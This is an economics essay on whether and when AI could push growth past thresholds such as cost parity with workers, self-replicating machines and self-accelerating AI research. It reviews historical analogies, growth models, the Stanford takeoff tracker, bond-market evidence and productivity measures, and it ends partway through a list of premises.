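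Smith knew that slow growth is hard to confirm. He was sure that England produced far more than it had a century earlier, but he remarked that hardly five years had passed in that time without some able writer claiming to prove that the nation was declining. Progress was so gradual, he explained, that people had to compare periods far apart to see it. He did not think growth would continue forever. Once a country had acquired all the wealth that its land, climate and position allowed, its wages and profits would both be low. He thought China had perhaps long been as rich as its laws and institutions permitted.

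Figures compiled much later suggest there was little to see in 1776. Maddison's estimates, as Hansen and Prescott report them, put British output per hour at 0.82 dollars in 1700, 0.84 in 1780 and 1.21 in 1820 (in 1985 prices), so growth rose from 0.03% a year before 1780 to 0.9% after. Nobody had yearly accounts of any kind at the time. If these rough estimates are right and σ was 2 points, even someone with perfect yearly accounts from 1780 onwards would have needed until about 1820 to confirm the change. If bad harvests made σ 4 points, confirmation would have taken until about 1940.

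Malthus had good evidence for his theory. Where land was plentiful, as in North America, population was doubling in about 25 years, and English real wages had fallen slightly over the decades before he wrote. Galor and Weil find it ironic that people began to escape the trap only shortly before he described it. But his mechanism was still working, and population was growing faster as output grew, so the first effects of the takeoff seemed to confirm his theory.

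When Ricardo wrote, machines were common and the Luddites had already attacked them. In 1821 he added a chapter on whether machinery harms workers, but his forecast rested on land. As population grew, farmers would have to cultivate worse soil, food would become more expensive, and employers would have to pay higher money wages to keep workers alive. Profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. He acknowledged that better machines and farming methods would interrupt this decline from time to time, but he expected the limits of the land to push profits down in the end.

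The historian E. A. Wrigley argues that this pessimism was reasonable. In what he calls an organic economy, where food, materials and energy all come from the land, growth makes land scarcer, which eventually slows growth. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo all knew of coal, and Smith mentions steam engines, but they did not see that coal undermined the assumption about land on which their forecasts depended.

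If Wrigley is right, longer records would not have helped the classical economists foresee the takeoff, because several more centuries of wages and rents from organic economies would have strengthened the case for diminishing returns. The useful evidence was the cost of getting mechanical work from coal instead of muscle, which in 1776 interested mainly mine owners.

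## Where the threshold lies in models of AI-driven growth

The modern counterpart of the cost of coal power is the cost of having AI do a task that an employer now pays a worker to do. Models of AI-driven growth contain two other thresholds, one for machines that build more machines and one for AI that improves AI. An economy can cross any one of the three without crossing the others, and crossing one doesn't necessarily cause a takeoff.

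### When a machine is cheaper than a worker

A firm that wants to cut costs gives a task to AI once the AI does it for less than a worker. If AI now costs c times as much as the worker and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, that happens after

years = ln c / ln f

If AI costs 100 times the wage today, it reaches the threshold in almost seven years if its cost halves each year, just under three if the cost falls fivefold a year, and two if it falls tenfold. At the fivefold rate, misjudging today's cost by a factor of two shifts the predicted date by about five months. In Hansen and Prescott's model, where factories improve slowly, the same mistake shifts the date by 70 years.

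The relevant cost is the cost of a finished task, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the result. It can rise even as computing gets cheaper, if AI systems use more computing on each task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared costs for one kind of research, speeding up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, people had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that another 1% speedup would take people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. It then gave AI models a budget of up to $10,000 for the same task, but AI has so far made only small contributions.

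An AI agent may be cheaper than a person for the first few improvements and more expensive for later ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. Even one job may therefore have no single crossing date. Across the economy, the crossings could take many years. Suppose the cost of AI ranges from the worker's wage for the easiest tasks to a million times the wage for the hardest, with tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If costs fall fivefold a year, about 12% of tasks cross each year for almost nine years.

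Machines can also become worth using without getting any cheaper, because wages rise. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy that can use its capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that do everything a worker does. Its output is

Y = A E^α (L + θM)^(1−α)

where E is equipment, L is the number of workers, M is the capital turned into robots and θ is the number of workers that one unit of robots replaces. As long as there are no robots, another unit of equipment adds αY/K to output, where K is all capital, and a first unit of robots would add θ(1−α)Y/L. Robots pay when the second amount is larger, which means

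K/L > α / ((1−α) θ)

If α is one-third, robots become profitable once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. Suppose capital per worker starts at a tenth of that level and grows by 2% a year. Robots then become profitable in 116 years without any progress in robotics, or in less than ten years if they get 20% cheaper every year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that an economy will probably cross this threshold eventually, whether or not current data suggest it is close. Robots, unlike factories, need no workers, so high wages hasten this switch but delay the one in Hansen and Prescott's model.

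Growth does not jump when robots become profitable, since the first robots add only as much to output as the equipment they replace. The takeoff that follows can last generations or a decade, depending on how quickly robots get cheaper. Suppose an economy has a constant population, grows by 2% a year, invests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If robots never get cheaper, Trammell and Korinek's equations imply growth of 2.9% a year after 50 years and 5.7% after a century. If robots get 20% cheaper every year, growth reaches about 10% after five years and 21% after ten, while wages fall by 6% a year.

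### Machines that build machines

In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers or improving technology brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are too few people to operate them. If machines did all the work, output would be proportional to capital, Y = qK, where q is output per unit of capital. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, the growth rate is

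g = sq − δ

With s = 0.25, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, growth is 7.5% a year, so output doubles about every nine years without any further invention.

Full automation is not enough for a takeoff, because machines must also be productive relative to what they cost to build. At the same rates of investment and wear, the economy would grow by only 2% a year if q were 0.28, and not at all if q were 0.2. If q starts at 0.5 and rises by 2% a year, annual growth in the capital stock rises from 7.5% to 10.2% after ten years and 13.6% after twenty.

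Automating only the production of machines would have a weaker effect. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines, but consumer goods still need labour, which makes up a constant share of their cost. If that share is two-thirds, consumption grows only a third as fast as capital, or 2.5% a year in the example above. Living standards could then rise at an almost ordinary pace even while the number of factories grew rapidly.

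Natural resources would still limit growth in an economy that no longer needed labour. If a fixed factor receives a constant share of income, long-run growth equals productivity growth divided by that share. With labour as the fixed factor and a share of two-thirds, productivity growth of 1% a year gives output growth of 1.5%. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%. If resources were the only fixed factor and their share were 5%, the same productivity growth would give output growth of 20% a year. But that share could rise as machines multiplied, which would lower the limit on growth. Trammell and Korinek expect this to happen eventually if resources are hard to replace, but only after a long period of acceleration.

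### Research that speeds itself up

Research is different because its product, knowledge, can improve the researchers themselves when they are AI systems. A common model of research is

growth rate of A = R^λ A^(−β)

where A is technology and R is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, as in Charles Jones's model of the world economy, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. Suppose automated research makes R proportional to A^m, so that better technology brings more research effort. Then

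growth rate of A ∝ A^(mλ − β)

Growth accelerates hyperbolically if mλ is greater than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and fades if mλ is smaller.

Whether an economy satisfies this condition doesn't change while m, λ and β are fixed. The condition becomes a threshold only if something raises m, as automation would. If machines do the research but production still needs people, doubling technology roughly doubles output and the machines available for research, so m is about 1. In Trammell and Korinek's version with partly automated production, m is 1/(1−α), where α is capital's share of income, because part of the extra output from better technology is invested in more machines, which raise output further.

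Estimates of λ/β show how large m would have to be:

| Field | Estimate of λ/β | Value of m above which growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | 3 |
| Whole economy, with researchers of constant ability | 3/5 | 1.7 |
| AI software | above 1 | below 1 |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 0.2 |

Trammell and Korinek take the first of these figures from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. By that estimate, automating research alone would not produce an explosion, because capital's share of income would have to exceed two-thirds for m to exceed 3. The figures for software and chips are more favourable, but they are based on the assumption that these industries did not benefit from discoveries made elsewhere.

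Research could speed up for a while even below the threshold. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is about the number of human researchers worldwide, and the computing power of these chips has doubled roughly every ten months. Such a surge in research could also help people automate production, which has a more certain effect on growth.

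Adding researchers may not speed up progress if experiments have to be done one after another. Competition could also hold research back, because an inventor profits only until somebody invents something better. If AI makes rival inventions arrive sooner, each inventor earns less. In one model Trammell and Korinek discuss, partial automation of research even slows growth.

Looking at each industry separately can also make the threshold seem further away than it is. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) connect several kinds of research and let higher output fund more of it. Suppose 1% better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.4%, while 1% better chips raises the yearly improvement in chips by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Neither industry could accelerate alone, because 0.7 is below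 1. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, so together they accelerate.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of research in other fields. The simulation assumes this automation, so it does not predict when the six years would start. Bottlenecks don't change the conclusion as long as task automation advances fast enough, which is the assumption other economists doubt most.

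### Whether AI research has reached its threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. By this they mean that progress in AI would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same. They divide the feedback into three links, each measured by the percentage change that a 1% change brings about. AI accelerates by itself if

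(effect of research effort on algorithms) × (effect of AI capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capabilities) > 1

They set the first link to 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled every year. An algorithm is more efficient if it lets a model reach the same performance with less computing. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and treat each additional point as the same percentage increase in capabilities. On that scale, they estimate the third link at 6.5. The middle link must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

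The estimated gain comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same range. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening.

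The margin is less secure than the figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold depends on which one is right:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers every stage of building a model, whereas the threefold one covers only the first stage of training. If the tenfold estimate is right and nothing else changes, a gain of 9% per point is enough. But the fourfold gain comes from engineers' reports of their own gains, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point, which is too little in every row. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, as laboratories use more AI in their own research,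 and that would raise the threshold.

Averaging over 16 points can also hide a recent crossing. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it was 19% per point, which is above the main threshold. The data are consistent both with a loop that is much too weak and with one that recently became strong enough.

An acceleration could also be short. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing to zero, the total would only halve. Some better algorithms also need more computing before they make a difference. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly uses up the improvements it can make and progress then slows until something removes the next obstacle.

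They also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, but slowly at managing a project or nursing a patient. AI research could then cross its threshold without an economic takeoff.

### Tasks that stay human

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that "weak links" will slow any acceleration. A person today has about 100 million times as many transistors on their desk as someone in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

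How tightly the remaining tasks limit output depends on how well one task can stand in for another. Trammell and Korinek use a formula that combines the outputs of all tasks,

Y = (average of Yᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. A negative ρ means that the tasks are poor substitutes, so having too little of one holds back the whole. Suppose ρ is −1 and tasks that make up a share x of all costs become free and unlimited. The formula then gives an increase in output by a factor of 1/(1−x). That is about 2% if the tasks make up 2% of costs, a doubling if they make up half, and a tenfold rise if they make up 90%. Most of the gain comes from the last tasks.

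Research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how well it performs them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. If computing made up the rest and ρ were −1, unlimited research labour would speed up research by only 50%. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, and an attempt that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

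Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American data to measure the effects of automation so far. Within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so productivity in a task grows faster once machines do it. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation. But if tasks that make up a tenth of all costs move to machines, a 3-point advantage adds only 0.3 points to growth, and that gain shrinks as those tasks' share of costs falls.

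Their forecast is correspondingly cautious. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports that it puts output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. Over 14 years, that gain adds slightly less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Because growth normally varies from year to year, an economist would need about 400 years of data to confirm an increase that small.

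The best reply is that weak links exist but may not last as long as claimed. With ρ at −1, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that growth can settle at twice the rate at which the remaining human tasks disappear, provided investment keeps up. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, growth is 2% a year, and if they take over 5%, it is about 10%. Weak links thus explain why past automation produced steady growth, but they don't determine how fast future automation will be. American growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years, which is good evidence about the effects of machines that replaced some human abilities but weaker evidence about machines that could replace all of them.

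Defenders of weak links can point out that automation keeps creating new tasks for people. Trammell and Korinek agree that this makes full automation further away than today's list of occupations suggests. They add that people have a limited set of abilities, so machines with all of them could also do the new tasks. This answers the objection only for machines that match people in everything, including physical work.

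The resulting growth paths differ enormously:

| Forecast | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, as reported by Coey | Human tasks continue to limit output for decades | Output 4% higher by 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, as reported in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) | "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of chip performance | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 |
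| Bayesian Investor's own view | Automation happens earlier | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other research | Infinite growth within six years |

Much of this range comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do and when. The models don't settle those questions, because each takes at least part of the answer as given. Jones and Tonetti also mark their figures as preliminary.

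### Labour now and land then

Labour limits growth today much as land did before the Industrial Revolution. The formula for the farming economy was Y = L^α (AX)^(1−α), in which the number of people, L, could grow but land, X, was fixed. A standard formula for a modern economy is Y = K^α (BL)^(1−α), in which the stock of machines, K, can grow, the supply of labour, L, is nearly fixed, and B is technology that makes workers more productive. A modern economy adds machines until output per machine returns to its usual level, just as a farming population grew until income per person did.

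By this comparison, today's wages correspond to the land rents of the farming economy, since both are income from the input that cannot be multiplied. Factories and coal allowed production to grow without more land, and AI might likewise allow it to grow without more workers. American farmland then lost most of its value relative to GDP, and under full automation labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Wages themselves could still rise if people and machines remained imperfect substitutes, but they could fall if robots improved much faster than other technology.

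One important difference is that the farming economy was stagnant, whereas today's grows by about 2% a year because B keeps improving, so AI would speed up growth instead of starting it. The other is who gets the extra output. When farming improved, the gain fed a larger population. Machines that multiply need energy and repairs, but their owners keep the rest of what they produce. Average income would rise, but people who live on wages might gain little.

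AI could also restore the feedback between population and ideas in Kremer's model, which weakened when richer parents started to have fewer children. With AI, higher output would pay for more chips to run more AI researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that standard models generally predict explosive growth once an economy can expand its labour force by reinvesting output. Trammell and Korinek note that Kremer's model has the same structure, with people in place of machines.

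The new link would be much faster, since world population took about 35 years to double at its peak growth rate of 2% a year, while the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles in ten months. But a large population was never enough by itself, as the example of China shows, so millions of AI researchers might also achieve little without useful data, room to experiment and firms that apply their results.

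Unlike parents in Galor and Weil's model, AI laboratories are deliberately working towards the change. They can plan for it, and they or others can delay it. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A threshold that depends on investment can therefore get further away as well as closer.

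AI is also much easier to measure than early technology. Nobody in 1750 could have estimated the threshold in Galor and Weil's model, but Cunningham and colleagues can roughly estimate both the threshold for AI research and how far away it is now. The weakest part of their estimate is how much an improvement in AI adds to research, which a laboratory could measure by giving a newer model to randomly chosen teams. Laboratories could also publish what share of their research budgets they spend on running AI, since Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this.

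## What the indicators of an AI takeoff show

Most published indicators of an AI takeoff come from the national accounts, which measure the whole economy but not how close it is to any threshold. Economists were searching these accounts for signs of a computer-driven takeoff before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel laureate Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether computers were about to push growth above 20% a year, the rate at which he would speak of a singularity. In his model, firms use labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital (computers, software and so on), which improves quickly. Output then grows at the rate

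g = s × (growth of effective capital) + (1 − s) × (growth of labour)

where s is capital's share of income, and effective capital counts improvements in quality as well as quantity.

The result depends on how easily capital replaces labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income, s, rises towards 1 as computers get cheaper, and growth rises with it. If it is below 1, s falls and labour limits growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Capital's share rises for decades beforehand, so an observer could see the explosion coming.

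Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. Two were weakly positive because capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising. Three were negative. Productivity growth had slowed since the 1950s, the ratio of capital to output was not accelerating, and he found no sign of large productivity gains missing from the statistics. The sixth was ambiguous because he could not tell from the data whether the elasticity was above or below 1.

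Even the tests that pointed toward a takeoff suggested it was decades away. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share reaches about 80%, which would happen around 2100 at that pace.

That date is reliable only if the trend continues. Someone in Hansen and Prescott's farming economy could have extrapolated wages just as carefully and concluded that factories would never come. If AI becomes cheaper than workers at many tasks within a few years, capital will replace labour more easily than it did in Nordhaus's data, which end around 2015.

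### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns this approach into a monthly monitor of the American economy. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker and now calls it the Transformation Tracker. The tracker keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It leaves out the elasticity and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes timely figures for them.

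The lab also leaves out the ratio of capital to output, because a takeoff could raise or lower it. Firms might first build a lot of equipment that adds little to output, which would raise the ratio. But once machines do all the work, output is Y = qK, so the ratio is 1/q, and it falls as machines become more productive.

Of the additions, capital's share of income along the whole supply chain is the closest to a threshold. Suppose a chip maker pays 20% of its revenue to the owners of its capital, 30% to its workers and 50% to suppliers, who divide their own revenue in the same way. Owners of capital then receive 20% directly, 10% through the suppliers, 5% through the suppliers' suppliers, and so on, for a total of 40%. A total of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without paid human work.

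The lab's update of 1 July 2026 gives these readings:

| Indicator | Evidence of a takeoff | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Close to its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively outside its historical range |
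| Capital's share of income | Strong | A long rise continues |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak earlier this century |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D assets | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
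| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | A long rise continues |
| Growth of primary energy use | Neutral | Close to its historical average |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Of the twelve indicators, two are now strong, four mild and six neutral. The June copy of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* listed two strong, three mild and seven neutral, with "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". Since then, only the reading for real interest rates has changed, from neutral to mild, and the lab's overall verdict has stayed the same.

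### What a strong reading means

To rate an indicator, the lab fits a straight line to its values up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997, and models how long deviations from the line usually last. It then simulates many alternative histories, fits a new line to each, and simulates possible values after 2019. The resulting range allows for both ordinary fluctuations and uncertainty about the line.

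The lab compares the latest one-year average with this range. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence for a takeoff, and a value between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against a takeoff, and any other value is neutral.

The range is centred on the line's value in 2010, not on its extension to the present, so an indicator can reach the strong category just by continuing an old trend. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997, and the simulated values have a standard deviation of 2 points. The cut-off for strong evidence is then 3.3 points above the 2010 level, which the indicator reaches in 2021 without any change in the trend. If it had stopped rising in 2019, it would still count as mild evidence today.

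The lab chose this deliberately because it regards a trend that persists as evidence. That makes sense in Nordhaus's model, where capital's share rises for decades before growth explodes. It makes less sense as a test of whether AI has changed anything, because both strong readings come from long rises that began before generative AI. Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, because the usual accounts count all income except pay as capital income, including monopoly profits and the rental value of homes.

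A second weakness is that using twelve indicators raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing had changed since 2010 and each indicator independently had a 5% chance of a strong reading, at least one would be strong 46% of the time and at least two 12% of the time. Six or more would be mild or strong, as in July, only 2% of the time. But the indicators are not independent, because software appears in two of them and a boom in data centres could raise several at once. Old trends and overlapping measures explain the July readings better than chance does.

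The neutral readings are weak evidence too. If yearly output growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, growth over a year would have to exceed its 2010 level by 3.3 points to count as strong evidence. The tracker could therefore detect explosive growth fairly soon after it began, but would usually miss a lasting rise of 1 point.

Other researchers also find that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes a steep rise in data centre investment that has pushed up memory chip prices. It attributes the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to changes that came before generative AI. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) traces about half of the acceleration in American labour productivity since 2017 to making and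 using software. The acceleration began five years before ChatGPT, but the finding suggests that information technology was already becoming more important to growth.

### What bond markets expect

Interest rates could give earlier warning than output because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will make people rich or kill them. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who doubt that they will be alive. In the standard model, leaving out uncertainty, the real rate is

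r = ρ + h + θg

where ρ is impatience, h is the yearly probability of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and h is zero. With expected growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If investors became convinced that growth would be 2% for ten years and 10% for the next twenty, expected growth over the thirty years would average 7.3%. The 30-year real rate would rise to 8.3% as soon as they were convinced, ten years before growth sped up.

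In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong about it. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

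Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The standard model predicts instead that good news about AI should push long-term rates up.

Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern held after dropping up to three releases, and after controlling for other economic news. But thirty releases is a small sample, and yields seem to have begun falling before the release dates. Andrews and Farboodi suggest the early decline may have occurred because outside experts had early access to some models.

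In the standard model, these falls mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange for investors to become more pessimistic about growth whenever AI turned out better than expected, and there are other possible explanations. AI may make shareholders richer while lowering the expected consumption of people who mainly hold bonds, who then save more. Wealthy people who gain from AI may save much of their gains, or faster growth may improve public finances and make government debt safer.

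In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, because people differ in how AI affects them. If that is possible, low rates are only weak evidence against a takeoff, and the mild rise that Stanford's tracker counts in favor of a takeoff is only weak evidence for one. The bond data suggest that investors take AI seriously, but don't show whether or when investors expect a takeoff.

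### Measures closer to the thresholds

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated that month, reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

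Several estimates from the first half of 2026 put the horizon's doubling time at about four months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours in about 13 months. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, this would take almost two years.

Longer horizons bring more jobs within reach of AI, but they do not show whether AI does those jobs more cheaply than people. The horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks, and a model that fails half the time needs somebody to check its work. Carollo and colleagues note that measured capabilities are hard to translate into productivity.

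The share of AI research done by AI is more directly relevant to the feedback threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an independent check would be valuable. However, the company also found that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

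The two results are compatible. In Trammell and Korinek's formula for tasks that are poor substitutes (with ρ = −1), making 26% of the work free and unlimited would speed up the work as a whole by only 35%. Doubling the speed would require half the work to become free, and work that people supervise isn't free. The rapid rise in Claude's share therefore shows that automation is spreading through the laboratory, not that research has begun to accelerate by itself.

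Adoption figures are easier to find but harder to interpret. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, and argues that this figure is completely uninformative. That is an exaggeration, but the figure does count a firm whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot for help the same as one that has handed over its bookkeeping to AI. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI little or not at all.

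Payroll data are more informative, because they may show where AI is already replacing people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) covers 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22-25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The gap had reached about 18% by April 2026. Employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people delegate whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear relationship with the use of AI as an assistant.

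One would expect this if AI had become cheaper than junior staff at some tasks. But workers aged 22-25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, and the gap across all ages is less than 1 point a year. One of the other studies that the lab cites attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work instead. Another found similar age patterns in Denmark, but no difference between firms that encouraged AI use and firms that did not.

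The cost of AI relative to wages would be a better guide to the profitability threshold. Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking two things, the rental price of AI capital and the share of income that it earns. Their formula connects them:

ln(AI capital's income / labour's income) = constant + (σ − 1) ln(wage / rental price of AI)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. With a σ of 1.25, halving the price of AI relative to wages raises AI's income relative to labour's by only 19%. If σ were exactly 1, AI's share would not change however cheap it became. A stable income share therefore doesn't show that AI is still expensive.

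Official statistics understate how far AI has spread. When a law firm rents AI through a cloud subscription, for example, the accounts treat the payment as an everyday expense and record the capital income at the software company. Official price indexes also miss much of the improvement in AI's quality. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial price index that, on its own, points to extensive use of AI in the coming years. Their estimates of how firms respond are more cautious, probably because many firms have not yet reorganised their work around AI.

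The AI industry is growing far faster than the rest of the economy. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 to $47 billion. That is still only 0.037% of the world economy, so the rise could not have shown up in world output figures. If revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would equal world output by the end of 2029, which is impossible.

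Whether a larger AI industry would free growth from labour depends on how much human work its supply chain needs. If chip factories, power stations and data centres still employ many people for every dollar of AI they supply, labour will limit the industry's growth. Nobody seems to have published a serious estimate of labour's share of income in this supply chain. Stanford's figures for electronics come closest, and they show no move towards machines making more machines without human labour. But they cover much more than AI, and high profits on scarce chips could raise capital's share even without any factory automation.

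### Investment that lowers measured productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a powerful new technology can lower measured productivity at first. A company that adopts AI has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and organise its data. This work is an investment, but the accounts mostly record it as an ordinary cost. The company therefore seems to produce less with the same staff, until the investment starts to raise output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this path a J-curve, because productivity dips before it rises.

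If firms across the economy raise this unrecorded investment from zero to 5% of output over five years, measured growth is about 1 percentage point a year too low during that time. If they later cut the investment back at the same pace, measured growth is about 1 point a year too high, on top of any gains from the technology. Growth figures alone therefore don't show how much of a rise in growth comes from the technology and how much from the cut in investment.

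Brynjolfsson thinks AI has begun to raise American productivity. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he puts productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. The Decoder objects that spending on AI infrastructure could have caused much of the growth in output, and points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. He acknowledges that confirming a trend takes several quarters, and the lab he directs still rates labour productivity as neutral in its tracker.

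The J-curve is a plausible reason to expect the statistics to show little at first, but it can hide only a limited amount of growth. To make growth of 10% a year look like 2%, unrecorded investment would have to rise from nothing to about 7% of output after one year and 31% after five, and people would notice that much work going into reorganisation.

### Whether flat output is evidence against a takeoff

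A sceptic can reasonably say that if AI were about to transform the economy, growth should have started to rise by now. The opposing argument is that flat output, meaning output that still grows at its usual rate, is no evidence against an imminent takeoff. Its premises are:

1. In some models, output grows at its usual rate until the economy crosses a threshold, however close the threshold is.
2. An AI takeoff would follow one of these models.
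3. Flat output is therefore just as likely shortly before an AI takeoff as it is when no takeoff is coming.
4. An observation that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's beliefs.

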